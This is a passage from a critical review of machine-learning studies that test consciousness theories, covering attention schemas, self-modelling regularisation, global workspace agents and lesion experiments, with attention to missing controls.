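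*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) tested more directly whether an attention schema makes one network better at judging another's attention. It adapted the fifth wiring to networks that sort pictures into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. In the networks with a schema, predicting their own attention accounted for 5% of the training weight.

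Farrell and colleagues recorded the attention scores of one network, the sender, and made a scrambled copy of each recording. They trained only the final layers of a second network, the receiver, to distinguish the real recordings from the scrambled ones. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Each figure in the table is the mean of 27 measurements.

| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema |
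|---|---|---|
| Sender with a schema | 80.87% | 70.61% |
| Sender without a schema | 54.58% | 52.78% |

A schema in the sender raised accuracy by 18 to 26 points. A schema in the receiver added 10 points when the sender also had one and less than 2 points otherwise. Farrell and colleagues suggest that when a network learns to predict its own attention, that attention also becomes more regular and therefore easier for other networks to interpret.

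The switches could be a simpler explanation. They set some attention scores to zero, and Farrell and colleagues recorded the scores after this step. A pattern with many zeros may be easier to distinguish from its scrambled copy even if the network that produced it does not predict itself. Testing a sender with switches but no prediction task would separate the two explanations.

In another experiment, two networks coloured a picture together. On every turn, each chose a set of pixels without knowing the other's current choice, and both received the reward

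$$R = \frac{0.5 \, n_{\text{new}}}{1 + 1.7 \, n_{\text{overlap}}}$$

where $n_{\text{new}}$ is the number of newly coloured pixels and $n_{\text{overlap}}$ the number that both chose. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned 2.04 on average, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without a schema 1.76. The average overlaps were 54.5, 54.9 and 57.8 pixels.

In the mixed pairs, the network with the schema coloured few pixels while its partner coloured more and more. Farrell and colleagues take this as a sign that the first network had become more predictable. But a network that colours few pixels also leaves its partner more room to colour, even if its choices are unpredictable.

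### Does added complexity explain the benefit?

Adding a schema to these networks also adds a recurrent module, prediction layers and switches. Farrell and colleagues therefore tested whether these extra components help a network learn any new task. They trained networks on one pair of picture categories, then retrained the final layers on another pair. Networks with and without a schema did not differ significantly on either the new pair ($p = 0.46$) or the original pair ($p = 0.73$). Farrell and colleagues conclude that the schema helps specifically with judging attention.

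The test is too weak to support that conclusion. Its reported statistical power is 0.11, so an experiment of this size would detect a real difference as large as the one observed only about one time in nine. Sorting pictures is also very different from judging attention patterns, and extra machinery could help with one and not the other. The experiment does not cover the colouring game, in which the networks learn from rewards.

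A matched control network would have all the same added components but learn to predict something other than its own attention, such as a blurred version of the picture.

### Self-modelling as regularisation

The idea that self-prediction makes networks more regular comes from Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*. Graziano and Ziman are also among its authors. They trained ordinary classifiers to predict some of their own hidden units' activations along with the correct category. Training minimised the loss

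$$\mathcal{L} = w_c L_c + \frac{w_s}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{a}_i - a_i)^2$$

where $L_c$ is the classification error, $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $\hat{a}_i$ is the network's prediction of it, and the weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ set the importance of the two tasks. If two units have activations of 2 and 0 and the network predicts 1 and 0, the second term is $0.5 \, w_s$. Training can reduce this term by improving the predictions, or by making the activations easier to predict. Premakumar and colleagues expected the second effect to make networks simpler, as regularisation does. (Regularisation is any addition to training that favours simpler solutions.)

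They measured simplicity in two ways. One was the standard deviation of the weights in the final layer, because weights close to zero have little effect. The other was the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT, which estimates how many parameters effectively matter. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of parameter settings near the solution whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. In simple cases, for small $\varepsilon$,

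$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

and $\lambda$ is the RLCT. With two parameters and the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the good settings form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is just $w_1^2$, the second parameter is irrelevant. The good settings form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and $\lambda$ falls to ½. For real networks, Premakumar and colleagues had to estimate the RLCT by random sampling, and they chose the sampling settings partly by inspecting the resulting curves.

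They ran every variant ten times. Before measuring complexity, they deleted the self-modelling outputs so that all the networks had the same structure.

| Task | Values of $w_s$ | Spread of final weights | RLCT | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 | Narrower, usually more so at higher $w_s$ | Lower, and falling as $w_s$ rises | Little change in most networks |
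| Small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 0.5, 1, 2 | Narrower, with no steady trend | Lower, and falling as $w_s$ rises | No improvement |
| Positive and negative film reviews (IMDB) | 100, 500 | Narrower, and more so at higher $w_s$ | Lower, and falling as $w_s$ rises | Slightly better |

The digit networks had 64, 128, 256 or 512 hidden units. When the self-modelling weight $w_s$ was 20 or 50, the two smallest sizes often failed to learn the digits, and their RLCT values became meaningless. The weight therefore has to suit the network. Self-modelling mostly makes the network simpler without making it more accurate.

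### Would another regulariser do the same?

The comparison network has no auxiliary task, so the experiment cannot show whether self-prediction in particular matters. Readers raised this problem in the comments on *self prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, a blog post by the research team. One pointed out that a network could predict zero for every activation and learn to keep its activations small. The second term of the loss would then be just a penalty on large activations, known as activation regularisation, and the network would have no self-model.

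The team replied with a short analysis. Suppose the predictions are a linear function of the same layer, $\hat{a} = Wa$. The self-modelling error is then

$$\|Wa - a\|^2 = \|(W - I)\,a\|^2$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which copies its input unchanged. This term penalises large activations only to the extent that $W$ fails to copy them, and it vanishes if the copy is perfect. In the team's experiments $W$ approached $I$ but did not reach it, so some pressure on the activations remained. They argue that the dynamics are more complex than a plain penalty on size, and said they would compare the two methods, but the discussion reports no result.

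The post also compares self-modelling with weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero regardless of the data. The two methods differ because the self-modelling term depends on how the activations vary together, but activation regularisation depends on the data too. The derivation also concerns the prediction weights $W$, which Premakumar and colleagues deleted before they measured complexity. The self-modelling term could affect the remaining classification weights only by changing the activations.

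The narrower classification weights are weak evidence against the simplest version of the rival account, in which the activations merely shrank. In that case, the network would need larger weights to classify with the same confidence, but it might have become less confident instead.

In the digit and review networks, the layer that predicts the activations receives those same activations as its input, so a perfect "self-model" would only copy its input. The photograph network had a harder task because it also had to predict the values entering its last hidden layer. Another commenter noted that the paper does not report how accurately the networks predict their own activations.

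Two controls would help to show whether self-modelling has a specific benefit. One network would have a penalty on the size of its activations, and another would predict the activations of a different trained network given the same input. If both became as simple as the self-modelling network, self-prediction would be one regulariser among many. Until someone runs these controls, regularity in Farrell and colleagues' senders is not good evidence for a specific benefit either.

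### Later work on attention self-models

In *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025) built a different kind of schema into transformers. Their module compresses the scores a transformer computes from its queries and keys into codes from a limited, learned set, then reconstructs the scores from those codes. It adds the reconstruction to the original scores, so the codes both describe attention and influence it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction as well as good performance on the main task.

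Saxena and colleagues report higher accuracy and faster learning on several sets of images, better results on noisy and unfamiliar images, and encouraging early results on text. Their design is new, so the work does not replicate the earlier experiments. They attribute the tolerance of noise to the compression, which raises the same question about controls, since compressing some other signal inside the transformer might help just as much.

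*Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, a position paper by Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues at the 2026 AAAI spring symposium, presented attention self-modelling as a promising basis for a test of consciousness in AI. It reports no new experiment and overstates some earlier findings. It credits the studies by Wilterson and Graziano and by Piefke and colleagues with improvements in cooperative tasks, although both studied a single agent. It also says Premakumar and colleagues showed that self-modelling networks predict others better and become more predictable to them. Premakumar and colleagues proposed this as a possible consequence, but their classifiers never interacted.

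Normandale and colleagues propose a test that is more useful than their summary. Researchers would look in a language model for a variable that seems to represent its attention, alter that variable, and check whether both the model's priorities and its reports about them change in predictable ways. This would test the schema's roles in control and reporting together, whereas the ball game tested only control. Researchers would still need to rule out variables that affect attention and speech without representing attention. For instance, altering the model's representation of the topic could change what it attends to and what it reports attending to, even if the model had no attention schema.

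## Multimodal and reinforcement-learning agents with a workspace, 2023 to 2026

VanRullen and Kanai proposed a global latent workspace with independent modules, a shared code and translation by cycle consistency. VanRullen's group in Toulouse has since built parts of it, first in a network that links pictures with descriptions and then in agents that act on what they perceive.

Most of these networks have the same wiring with or without a workspace, and extra training losses create the workspace. This makes it hard to tell whether a benefit comes from the workspace or from the losses themselves.

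### Four losses and one shared code

In *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*, Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen (2023) connected a vision module to a language module. They trained each module alone and then froze it. The vision module compresses a picture into 12 numbers. The language module either passes on a list of an object's attributes, such as its shape, position and colour, or compresses an English sentence into 12 numbers.

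Each module has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts the module's code into an intermediate layer that is also 12 numbers wide, and the decoder converts that layer back into the module's code. Let $x$ be the code of a picture and $y$ the code of its description, with encoders $e_v$ and $e_t$ and decoders $d_v$ and $d_t$. Four losses train the encoders and decoders, and each also applies in the opposite direction, from descriptions to pictures.

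| Loss | What it rewards | Needs matched pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | $d_t(e_v(x))$ is close to $y$ | Yes |
| Alignment | $e_v(x)$ and $e_t(y)$ point the same way if they match, and are at right angles if they don't | Yes |
| Half cycle | $d_v(e_v(x))$ is close to $x$ | No |
| Full cycle | $d_v(e_t(d_t(e_v(x))))$ is close to $x$ | No |

The cycle losses can use any picture or description, but they can't replace matched pairs entirely. Devillers and colleagues give the example of matching the letters a, b and c with the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Any one-to-one matching, even a wrong one, gives back the original letter when it is translated to a number and back. If the network learns from examples that a goes with 1 and c with 3, only the correct matching is left.

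Devillers and colleagues define the network as having a workspace if both encoders use the same code and the decoders can broadcast that code back to the modules. The first condition requires alignment, and the second requires at least one of the other losses. Without alignment, the two encoders can use the intermediate layer in unrelated ways, and the network amounts to two separate translators. The researchers could therefore remove the workspace by setting the weight of a loss to zero, without changing the number of parameters.

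The network does not fully implement global workspace theory, as Devillers and colleagues acknowledge. Only one module writes to the workspace at a time, so modules do not compete for access, and the network has no recurrence.

### What each loss is worth

The researchers ran most of their tests on two artificial datasets. Simple Shapes has 500,000 small pictures, each of a single coloured shape, and Factory has 200,000 pictures of a table in a simulated factory. They made matched data scarce by hiding which description belonged to which picture for all but a chosen number of pairs.

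| Losses in training | Translation with few pairs | Shared code |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Weak | None |
| Translation and alignment | Weak | Yes |
| Translation and full cycle | Much better | None |
| All four | Much better | Yes, and better aligned with few pairs |

On Simple Shapes, networks trained with cycle losses needed 5,000 pictures paired with attribute lists to translate as well as fully supervised networks did with about 30,000. With English sentences, they needed 4.5 times fewer pairs. In Factory, they needed about 7 times fewer pairs with attribute lists and 4.3 times fewer with sentences.

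These savings come from the cycle losses, not the workspace. The 4.3-fold saving shows this most clearly, because it comes from comparing a network trained only to translate with one also trained on the full-cycle loss, and neither network has a workspace.

Alignment matters when a network has to transfer a skill from one modality to another. Devillers and colleagues trained a classifier to find the odd one out among three encoded pictures, then tested it on encoded descriptions. It did well only if the encoders had been trained with the alignment loss. Without that loss, its accuracy fell considerably, though it stayed above the one in three expected from guessing. When the test used pictures, as in training, all the variants did about equally well.

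Training with alignment alone also gave worse results than training with all four losses. The researchers trained the encoders on all 500,000 pairs, then trained a simple classifier to recognise shapes from encoded pictures. The classifier was right 99.9% of the time with all four losses, 99.0% without the cycle losses, and 89.6% with alignment only. On ImageNet photographs, accuracy was 55.7% with all four losses and 50.3% with alignment only. This is probably because alignment rewards an encoder for keeping what a picture and its description have in common, while the other losses also penalise it for discarding the rest.

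Devillers and colleagues trained each network on the artificial datasets only once. On Simple Shapes, they chose the weight of each optional loss from three values, so they could try 27 combinations for the full network but only one for the translation-only network. Luck and unequal tuning could explain small differences, but probably not a sixfold reduction in the data needed.

### A policy that changes senses

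An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. In *Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of Reinforcement Learning policies through a Global Workspace* (Maytié, Devillers and colleagues, 2024), an agent learned a policy from one sense and then had to use it with another, without further training. The researchers first trained a workspace like the one from 2023 and froze it. They then trained the policy by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

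In the Simple Shapes task, the agent has to move a shape to the centre of the picture and turn it to point upwards. At each step it loses one point per pixel of distance and ten per radian of rotation, so it loses 15 points if the shape is 5 pixels away and 1 radian off. In the Factory task, a robot has to find a table and drive to it. In both tasks, the agent perceives either a picture or a list of attributes. The Factory attributes always include the table's position, but the picture may not show the table because the robot's camera may be facing the wrong way.

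Maytié and colleagues compared four ways of training the shared code:

- The full workspace has all four losses.
- The second version has no cycle losses.
- The third has only alignment, like the image-and-caption model CLIP.
- The fourth, AVAE, is an earlier method that reconstructs both senses and aligns their codes, but learns only from matched pairs.

They trained each version with all pairs and with few pairs (a quarter of the data in Factory and a hundredth in Simple Shapes), which gave four settings across the two tasks. They trained every policy with five seeds.

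| Shared code | Settings in which the policy transferred well |
|---|---|
| All four losses | 4 of 4 |
| No cycle losses | 0 of 4 |
| Alignment only | 0 of 4 |
| AVAE | 1 of 4 (Simple Shapes, all pairs) |

With the full workspace, the policy earned about as much reward on the new sense as on the one it had learned from. The version without cycle losses did well when it had all the pairs and the sense stayed the same, but it did worse when pairs were scarce. The alignment-only version did poorly even when the sense stayed the same. A second reinforcement-learning algorithm gave similar results in Simple Shapes.

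Maytié and colleagues credit the broadcast for much of this advantage. But the policy reads only what the encoders write to the workspace, so the decoders that would perform the broadcast are not used while the agent acts. They help earlier, because training them forces the encoders to preserve information. The experiment therefore shows that the broadcast losses produce a better encoding, but it does not test whether an agent benefits from sending the workspace's content back to its modules.

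In Factory, a policy that received pictures encoded by the workspace also did better than one that received the vision module's code directly. The workspace had learned from pictures matched with exact attributes, while the vision module had learned only from pictures. This extra training information may explain the gain, whether or not the resulting code is a workspace.

### Learning inside a world model

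In *Multimodal Dreaming*, Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen (2025) added a world model, a recurrent network that takes the workspace's content and an action and predicts the next content, the reward and whether the episode is over. Their agent, GW-Dreamer, is based on Dreamer, an existing algorithm in which the policy learns mostly from imagined episodes. Starting from one real observation, the world model can run on its own predictions for many steps while the policy trains.

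This workspace combines both senses into one code of ten numbers,

$$z = \tanh(\alpha_v z_v + \alpha_a z_a), \qquad \alpha_v + \alpha_a = 1$$

where $z_v$ and $z_a$ are the encoded picture and attributes. An additional loss trains the decoders to recover both senses from mixtures with different weights. While the agent learns its task, both weights stay at 0.5.

The task was again Simple Shapes. Maytié and colleagues counted the steps each agent took in the real environment before reaching 75% of the best return any agent achieved.

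| Agent | What it perceives | World model | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard algorithm | Pictures | No | Just under 1,000,000 |
| VAE-PPO | Separate codes for picture and attributes | No | 400,000 |
| GW-PPO | Workspace | No | 200,000 |
| Dreamer | Pictures and attributes | Yes | About 200,000 |
| VAE-Dreamer | Separate codes for picture and attributes | Yes | About 200,000 |
| GW-Dreamer | Workspace | Yes | 20,000 |

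VAE-Dreamer is the best control, since it also has a world model and works with compressed codes from the same two modules. It took ten times as many steps as GW-Dreamer, but GW-Dreamer's workspace was also trained on matched pairs, and the step count leaves out that data. GW-Dreamer also has a smaller code. Each module produces ten numbers, so VAE-Dreamer presumably has to predict twenty, which largely duplicate each other because the picture and the attributes describe the same shape. A network trained only to compress those twenty numbers into ten would show how much of GW-Dreamer's advantage comes from its smaller code.

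GW-Dreamer's final return was slightly below Dreamer's, and the comparison covers one simple environment. The published error bands show variation within a stretch of the training curve, not how much another training run would differ. This may not matter for a gap as large as tenfold, but the twofold gap between VAE-PPO and GW-PPO is less certain.

Maytié and colleagues then removed one sense from the trained agents. Both workspace agents stayed above the 75% threshold, while VAE-PPO, Dreamer and VAE-Dreamer failed completely. This test favours the workspace agents, because the experimenters set the remaining sense's weight to 1 by hand and the workspace had already been trained to reconstruct both senses from one. The other agents had neither advantage. A fairer control would be a VAE-Dreamer trained with one sense sometimes removed.

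### Chaining operations through a workspace

GW-Dreamer uses equal, fixed weights, so it never selects what enters its workspace. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025) focused on selection in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*. Their network adds two numbers by counting upwards. To add 3 to 2, it should copy the 2 into the workspace, send it through an "increment" module three times, and pass the resulting 5 to the output. Answers wrap around after 9, so adding 9 to 4 gives 3.

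A recurrent network called the router sets a gate for each of the three modules at every step. The gates are positive and add up to 1, and the new content of the workspace is

$$w_t = g_V \, e_V(V_t) + g_O \, O_t + g_D \, e_D(D_t)$$

where $V_t$ is the input module's state, $O_t$ the result of incrementing the previous content, and $D_t$ the output module's state. The functions $e_V$ and $e_D$ encode the two states for the workspace. The router receives only the number to be added and not the workspace's content, so it has to keep count itself.

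In the first version, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen built the modules by hand and trained only the router. The router learned the right sequences, and the network answered every test problem correctly. The second version reads one of the numbers from a handwritten digit. The researchers trained its workspace with the four losses from 2023, then the increment module with the gates set to the correct sequence, and finally the router. This version was right 90.0% of the time.

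They also tested the networks on adding numbers left out of training. For instance, a network that had learned to add numbers from 1 to 7 had to add 9. The workspace network did significantly better than an ordinary recurrent network and a transformer in every condition except when networks trained on 1 to 7 had to add 8. It also had fewer parameters. The other two networks mostly gave their answers from the start, while the workspace network took longer for larger numbers, as it should if it was counting.

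Extra losses can't explain this result, because the test used the hand-built version and all three networks trained on the same loss. But the workspace network started with a perfect increment operation, and the other two had to learn arithmetic from examples. The advantage may come from having that operation and being forced to use it step by step. A useful control would have the same modules and router but direct connections between the modules instead of a common store. Repeating the test with the handwritten digits, where the increment module is learned, would also help.

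### A navigation agent designed around the indicators

Dossa, Arulkumaran and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Perceiver tests, built an agent to meet all four of Butlin and colleagues' workspace indicators (*Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent*, 2024). The agent moves through 3D scans of real buildings to find an object that makes a sound, such as a dripping sink. The sound may stop before the agent arrives, so the agent has to remember what it heard and look for the object.

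Vision and hearing each have a recurrent module (GWT-1). The workspace is a working memory of limited size, and an attention mechanism weighs the picture, the sound and the memory's previous content (GWT-2). The agent can also attend to an empty input if nothing else is relevant. The memory's content returns to both sensory modules at the next step (GWT-3) and influences what the agent attends to next (GWT-4).

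The baseline has the same sensory modules and recurrent memory, but no attention and no connection from the memory back to those modules. Both agents learned by imitating 500,000 recorded moments of a program that had the route, with the same loss. Any difference between them must therefore come from the architecture or the training settings. Dossa and colleagues tested memories of 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 units, with five seeds for each size.

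The workspace agent reached its target in about 80% of episodes at every memory size except 256 units, where some runs did poorly. The baseline was less reliable, with success rates above 60% at every size. The gap was widest with small memories and disappeared with large ones. Since the workspace agent did about as well with 32 units as with 512, Dossa and colleagues conclude that the task requires little memory and is a poor test of capacity.

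The learning rates suggest another explanation for part of the pattern. Dossa and colleagues chose the settings for each agent and size from a search of ten runs, each half as long as the final training.

| Memory size | Workspace agent's learning rate | Baseline's learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.0012 | 0.0035 |
| 64 | 0.0019 | 0.0029 |
| 128 | 0.0003 | 0.0031 |
| 256 | 0.0045 | 0.0026 |
| 512 | 0.0012 | 0.0004 |

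The workspace agent's bad runs occurred at the memory size where its learning rate was by far the highest. The baseline's learning rate was high at the smaller sizes, where it was unreliable, and low at 512. High learning rates often make training unstable, so the baseline might have done better with small memories if the search had settled on lower rates. Training all ten agents at several fixed rates would show whether the workspace agent's advantage persists.

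The source of any difference from the baseline would be uncertain, because the baseline lacks both attention and broadcast, along with the parameters that attention requires. Testing two more variants, one without attention and one without broadcast, would separate the effects of the two mechanisms.

Dossa and colleagues also examined how the trained agents used their workspaces. When the memory was small, attention often mixed the senses and changed during an episode, but when it was large, attention settled almost entirely on one input near the start and stayed there. An agent can therefore have the architecture for state-dependent attention but hardly use it, and a tight bottleneck seems to encourage its use. The sensory modules gave more weight to the memory's broadcast than to the current picture or sound, which suggests that the agents relied on it.

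While the sound was playing, a separate network could identify the type of object from the contents of either agent's memory, but its accuracy dropped abruptly when the sound stopped. This result went against the theory, because a workspace is supposed to hold information after the stimulus has gone. The agents often found the object anyway, perhaps because they were already close enough to see it.

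### Workspaces around language-model agents

A workspace can also connect several language models without retraining. In *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (Shang, 2026), the modules are copies of a language model with different instructions. One retrieves memories, another proposes thoughts, a third criticises them, and a fourth selects one and decides whether to answer or keep thinking. The selected thought enters a shared short-term memory, which every module receives in the next round. If recent thoughts are too similar, the system makes the proposals more random.

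Shang presents equations, prompts and an algorithm, but no experiment, baseline or version without the workspace. The paper therefore contains no evidence that the design improves anything. A test would need a control with the same models, instructions and number of calls, in which the agents send messages directly to one another. Otherwise, a better score could come from the extra rounds of proposing and criticising.

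## Removing the workspace and the self-model from one agent, December 2025

Most of the studies so far built only one theory's structure into a network. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) put a global workspace and a self-model into the same agent, trained it, and then disabled each of them. The main comparisons use 20 seeds, more than most earlier studies, and Phua ran many controls. But some of the most striking results follow from how Phua connected the parts, and would have been the same whatever the agents had learned.

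### Four agents with one teacher

Phua compared four agents. The feedforward agent reacts only to its current observation, and the recurrent agent also has a memory. The third agent has a workspace of four slots, each holding 16 numbers, and its policy chooses actions based on the contents of the slots. The fourth has the workspace and a self-model.

The self-model takes 89 numbers as input: 64 from the recurrent memory, a 16-number summary of the workspace, the policy's scores for the seven possible actions, and two measures of uncertainty. It never receives the agent's view of the world. It turns its inputs into 64 new numbers, and a separate output uses only those to produce a confidence between 0 and 1.

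The agents act in simple grid worlds for up to 32 steps and see an area of 7 × 7 squares. They learned by imitating an oracle, a program that knows the rules and always acts correctly. Phua preferred imitation to learning from rewards because reward learning can fail for reasons unrelated to architecture, such as poor exploration. Phua discarded any run that matched the oracle on less than 95% of steps in new episodes, so the results describe agents that had mastered their task. The self-model agent was also trained to predict whether its own answer would be correct.

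### Confidence without a self-model

In Experiment 1, the agent walks to a place where one of two cues appears, obscured by varying amounts of noise. It then walks to one of two zones to report which cue it was. On half the trials it also states its confidence. A confidence above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins a point if the answer is right and loses one if it is wrong. Anything lower counts as opting out and scores zero.

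Phua tested each trained agent intact, then with the self-model's output set to zero. In this experiment, the policy takes its input directly from the workspace, not from the self-model.

| | Intact | Self-model removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Stated confidence | Tends to be higher on correct trials | About 0.54 on every trial |

Phua calls this a synthetic analogue of blindsight. But the confidence output has only one source of information, and setting that source to all zeros makes the output constant. A constant can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so the AUROC is exactly 0.50 in all 20 runs. Accuracy was also bound to stay about the same, because the lesion changed nothing between the cue and the answer. The 0.3-point gap is presumably variation between test episodes. Pasquali and colleagues chose not to cut the equivalent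 link in their blindsight simulation because the outcome would be obvious.

The lesioned agent also resembles a blindsight patient less than the AUROC suggests. Its constant confidence of 0.54 is above the betting threshold, so it bets on practically every trial. With 88.2% correct answers, it would earn about 0.76 points per bet. The patient GY, by contrast, was reluctant to bet on weak stimuli even when he was right. The AUROC does not reflect this difference because, according to *Measuring metacognitive performance*, it is insensitive to whether an observer generally prefers high or low confidence.

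The intact agents' AUROC of 0.92 is more informative, because connecting a confidence output to a self-model does not make the confidence accurate. Training had to achieve that. But it is hard to judge how good 0.92 is. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on large sets of human data and found that many of them depend strongly on how well people do the task. This problem does not affect Phua's comparison, because task accuracy barely changed. But Rahnev also warns that mixing conditions can strongly affect the scores, and Phua's cues varied in how noisy they were. An agent could get a high AUROC largely by being less confident when the cue was harder to see.

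Phua ran several controls on the self-model's content:

- Replacing its output with random noise, or shuffling it, also brought the AUROC down to about 0.50. This rules out the possibility that the confidence output only needs some activity on that connection, though an output with no other input could hardly have done better.
- After training, the self-model's 64 numbers varied in only about two independent ways. Those two dimensions predicted correctness 5.1 points better than an equally small summary from principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which data vary most.
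- With the self-model intact and the workspace switched off, the AUROC was 0.49. One might have feared that a monitor with nothing to monitor would report high confidence, but the agents opted out more often, on 13.6% of trials instead of 4.4%.

Principal component analysis, which isn't trained to judge correctness, came within about five points of the self-model. Much of the information about correctness must therefore have been easy to extract from the agent's other signals, which raises the question of whether the agent needs a self-model at all. In one failed run, where the intact agent's AUROC was near 0.5, a simple classifier that read the workspace did better than the self-model.

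Phua hypothesized that accurate confidence requires the self-model to represent the workspace's state again. Testing this would require training an agent without a self-model on the same confidence task, with its confidence output computed directly from the workspace. If that agent also reached 0.92, the lesion would have shown only that the original agent's confidence signal passed through its self-model.

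### One dissociation or two

Phua describes Experiment 1 as a double dissociation, a term from the study of brain damage. In a single dissociation, damage to one part of the brain impairs one ability and spares another. For example, the patient D.F. could not place a card in a slot when asked to, but could when told to act as if she were posting a letter. A double dissociation also requires the reverse case, in which damage to another part impairs the second ability and spares the first. The reverse case matters because one ability may be more fragile than the other, so that any damage would affect it first.

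By this definition, Experiment 1 shows a single dissociation. Removing the self-model impaired confidence and spared accuracy, but no lesion did the reverse. Switching off the workspace brought the AUROC to chance too, so it did not spare confidence.

To look for the reverse case, experimenters could damage the last step of the policy, so that the agent often walked to the wrong zone, and check whether its confidence still fell on the trials it got wrong. The self-model receives the policy's scores for each action, so it might detect some of these errors. The experimenters would have to allow for the drop in accuracy because of the dependence Rahnev found.

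### Switching off the workspace

The agent in Experiment 2 sees two cues, a colour and a type of object, and has to remember both while it moves around an empty room. It has to report the colour at an early signal and the object at a later one. Phua varied the size of the trained agents' workspace from four slots to two to none.

Besides accuracy, Phua used three measures of access:

- **Global broadcast index:** how evenly each slot's content resembles the content of the others.
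- **Ignition sharpness:** how steeply total activity in the workspace rises at its steepest point. In workspace theory, ignition is the sudden rise in activity when content becomes globally available.
- **No-report signature:** how well a simple classifier can identify the stimulus from the agent's internal state while the agent is prevented from reporting it, minus the score of the same classifier on shuffled labels.

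| Measure | Four slots | Two slots | Workspace off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with both reports correct | 99.5% | 28.1% | 0% |
| Correct decisions when asked to report | 89.2% | 19.6% | 14.1% |
| Global broadcast index | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0, by definition |
| Ignition sharpness | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0 |
| No-report signature (five seeds) | 0.51 | About 0.51 | −0.12 |

The accuracy scores look inconsistent, because an agent can't get both reports right more often than it gets either one right. Presumably each report period lasts several steps, and one correct step is enough for the episode to count.

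The collapse in the last column again follows from the agent's design. Phua routed the cues only through the workspace, which the paper calls "strong-lesion" wiring, so an agent without the workspace can only guess. Guessing among seven actions would give about the 14.1% observed. A check of the connections confirmed that the cues had no other route, which shows that Phua built the agent as intended but also that the lesion could have had no other outcome.

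The same design makes the feedforward and recurrent agents poor controls. They got 16.1% and 15.2% of steps right, compared with 90.7% for the workspace agent, but they have no workspace, so they never received the cues. Their failure doesn't show whether a recurrent memory with access to the cues could have done the task. He and Wu (2026) point out in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* that ablation shows only that information flows through a channel.

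The fall in the global broadcast index comes from its formula. For slot $i$, let $s_{ij}$ be the share of its total similarity to other slots that belongs to slot $j$. The index is the average over slots and time of

$$P_i = 1 - \sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij}^2$$

If four slots are equally similar, every share is 1/3 and the index is $1 - 3 \times 1/9$, or about 0.67. With two slots, each has only one partner, whose share is 1, so the index is 0. Phua's values of 0.66 and 0.03 are almost exactly these. The index also does not measure broadcast in the sense of workspace theory, since four identical slots would score the maximum even if no other part of the agent received their content.

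The failure of the two-slot agents is more interesting, because two slots should be enough to hold two cues. Phua compares it to what happens when people try to remember more items than they can hold. More likely, the policy failed because it had trained with four slots and had never read a workspace with half of them missing. The no-report signature fits this explanation, since the stimulus stayed fully readable at every size down to a single slot. However, that signature concerns only one two-way distinction, while the task requires both cues. Training agents with two slots from the start would show whether limited capacity or unfamiliarity caused the failure.

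Phua also followed a cue with a series of distractors, as in backward masking experiments with people. The cue's signal started at the same strength with four slots and with two. It outlasted four distractors in the larger workspace but was gone by the second distractor in the smaller one. Any store that holds a fixed number of items and overwrites old ones with new ones would behave much like this.

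### Noise in the workspace

In Experiment 3, Phua added random noise to the slots after the agent wrote to them and before anything read them. The measure, L75, is the amount of noise at which accuracy on the reports falls to 75%. The slots' values have a standard deviation of 1, so noise of 0.04 is 4% of their typical variation.

| Agent | L75 |
|---|---|
| Workspace agent | About 0.04 |
| Workspace agent with standard regularisation | 0.033 |
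| Workspace agent trained with noise in the slots | 0.035 |
| Self-model agent | Above 0.50 |
| Self-model agent with self-model off, policy reading the workspace | Above 0.50 |
| Workspace agent with a trained 64-number compressor | 0.023 |
| Recurrent agent with a self-model and no workspace | 0.063 |

The last two rows come from pilot runs with five seeds. The value in the last row isn't comparable with the others, because there the noise went into the recurrent memory and the agent could see the cues directly.

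Noise in the slots was bound to do some harm to a policy that reads them, but the wiring did not guarantee these results. It is surprising that such a low level of noise caused a drop from 100% to 75%, and that training with noise did not help. Phua calls the effect broadcast-amplification because the workspace spreads noise as widely as it spreads information. In this account, the self-model adds quality control.

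The fifth row of the table contradicts both parts of that account. With its self-model off, the fourth agent reads its actions from a noisy workspace, as the third agent does, but it remains robust. So a workspace need not be fragile, and the robustness does not require a self-model to filter the noise while the agent acts. Phua accepts the second point and attributes the robustness to the training or architecture of the self-model agents more broadly, but still concludes that broadcast without a monitor is brittle.

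Training is a plausible source, because learning to predict its own correctness may have led the fourth agent to write the cues into its slots more clearly, which would help any policy that reads them. A workspace agent with the same confidence target but no self-model would test this. The compressor doesn't test it, because Phua describes the compressor only as a replacement for the self-model's bottleneck, but it does make it less likely that compressing the workspace through a small layer is enough by itself.

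The size of the advantage also varies between runs. In the pilot, three of the five self-model agents stayed above 75% accuracy at the highest noise level. The other two fell below 75% at a noise level of about 0.17, which is still several times the level at which the workspace agent did.

### A brain measure that fell

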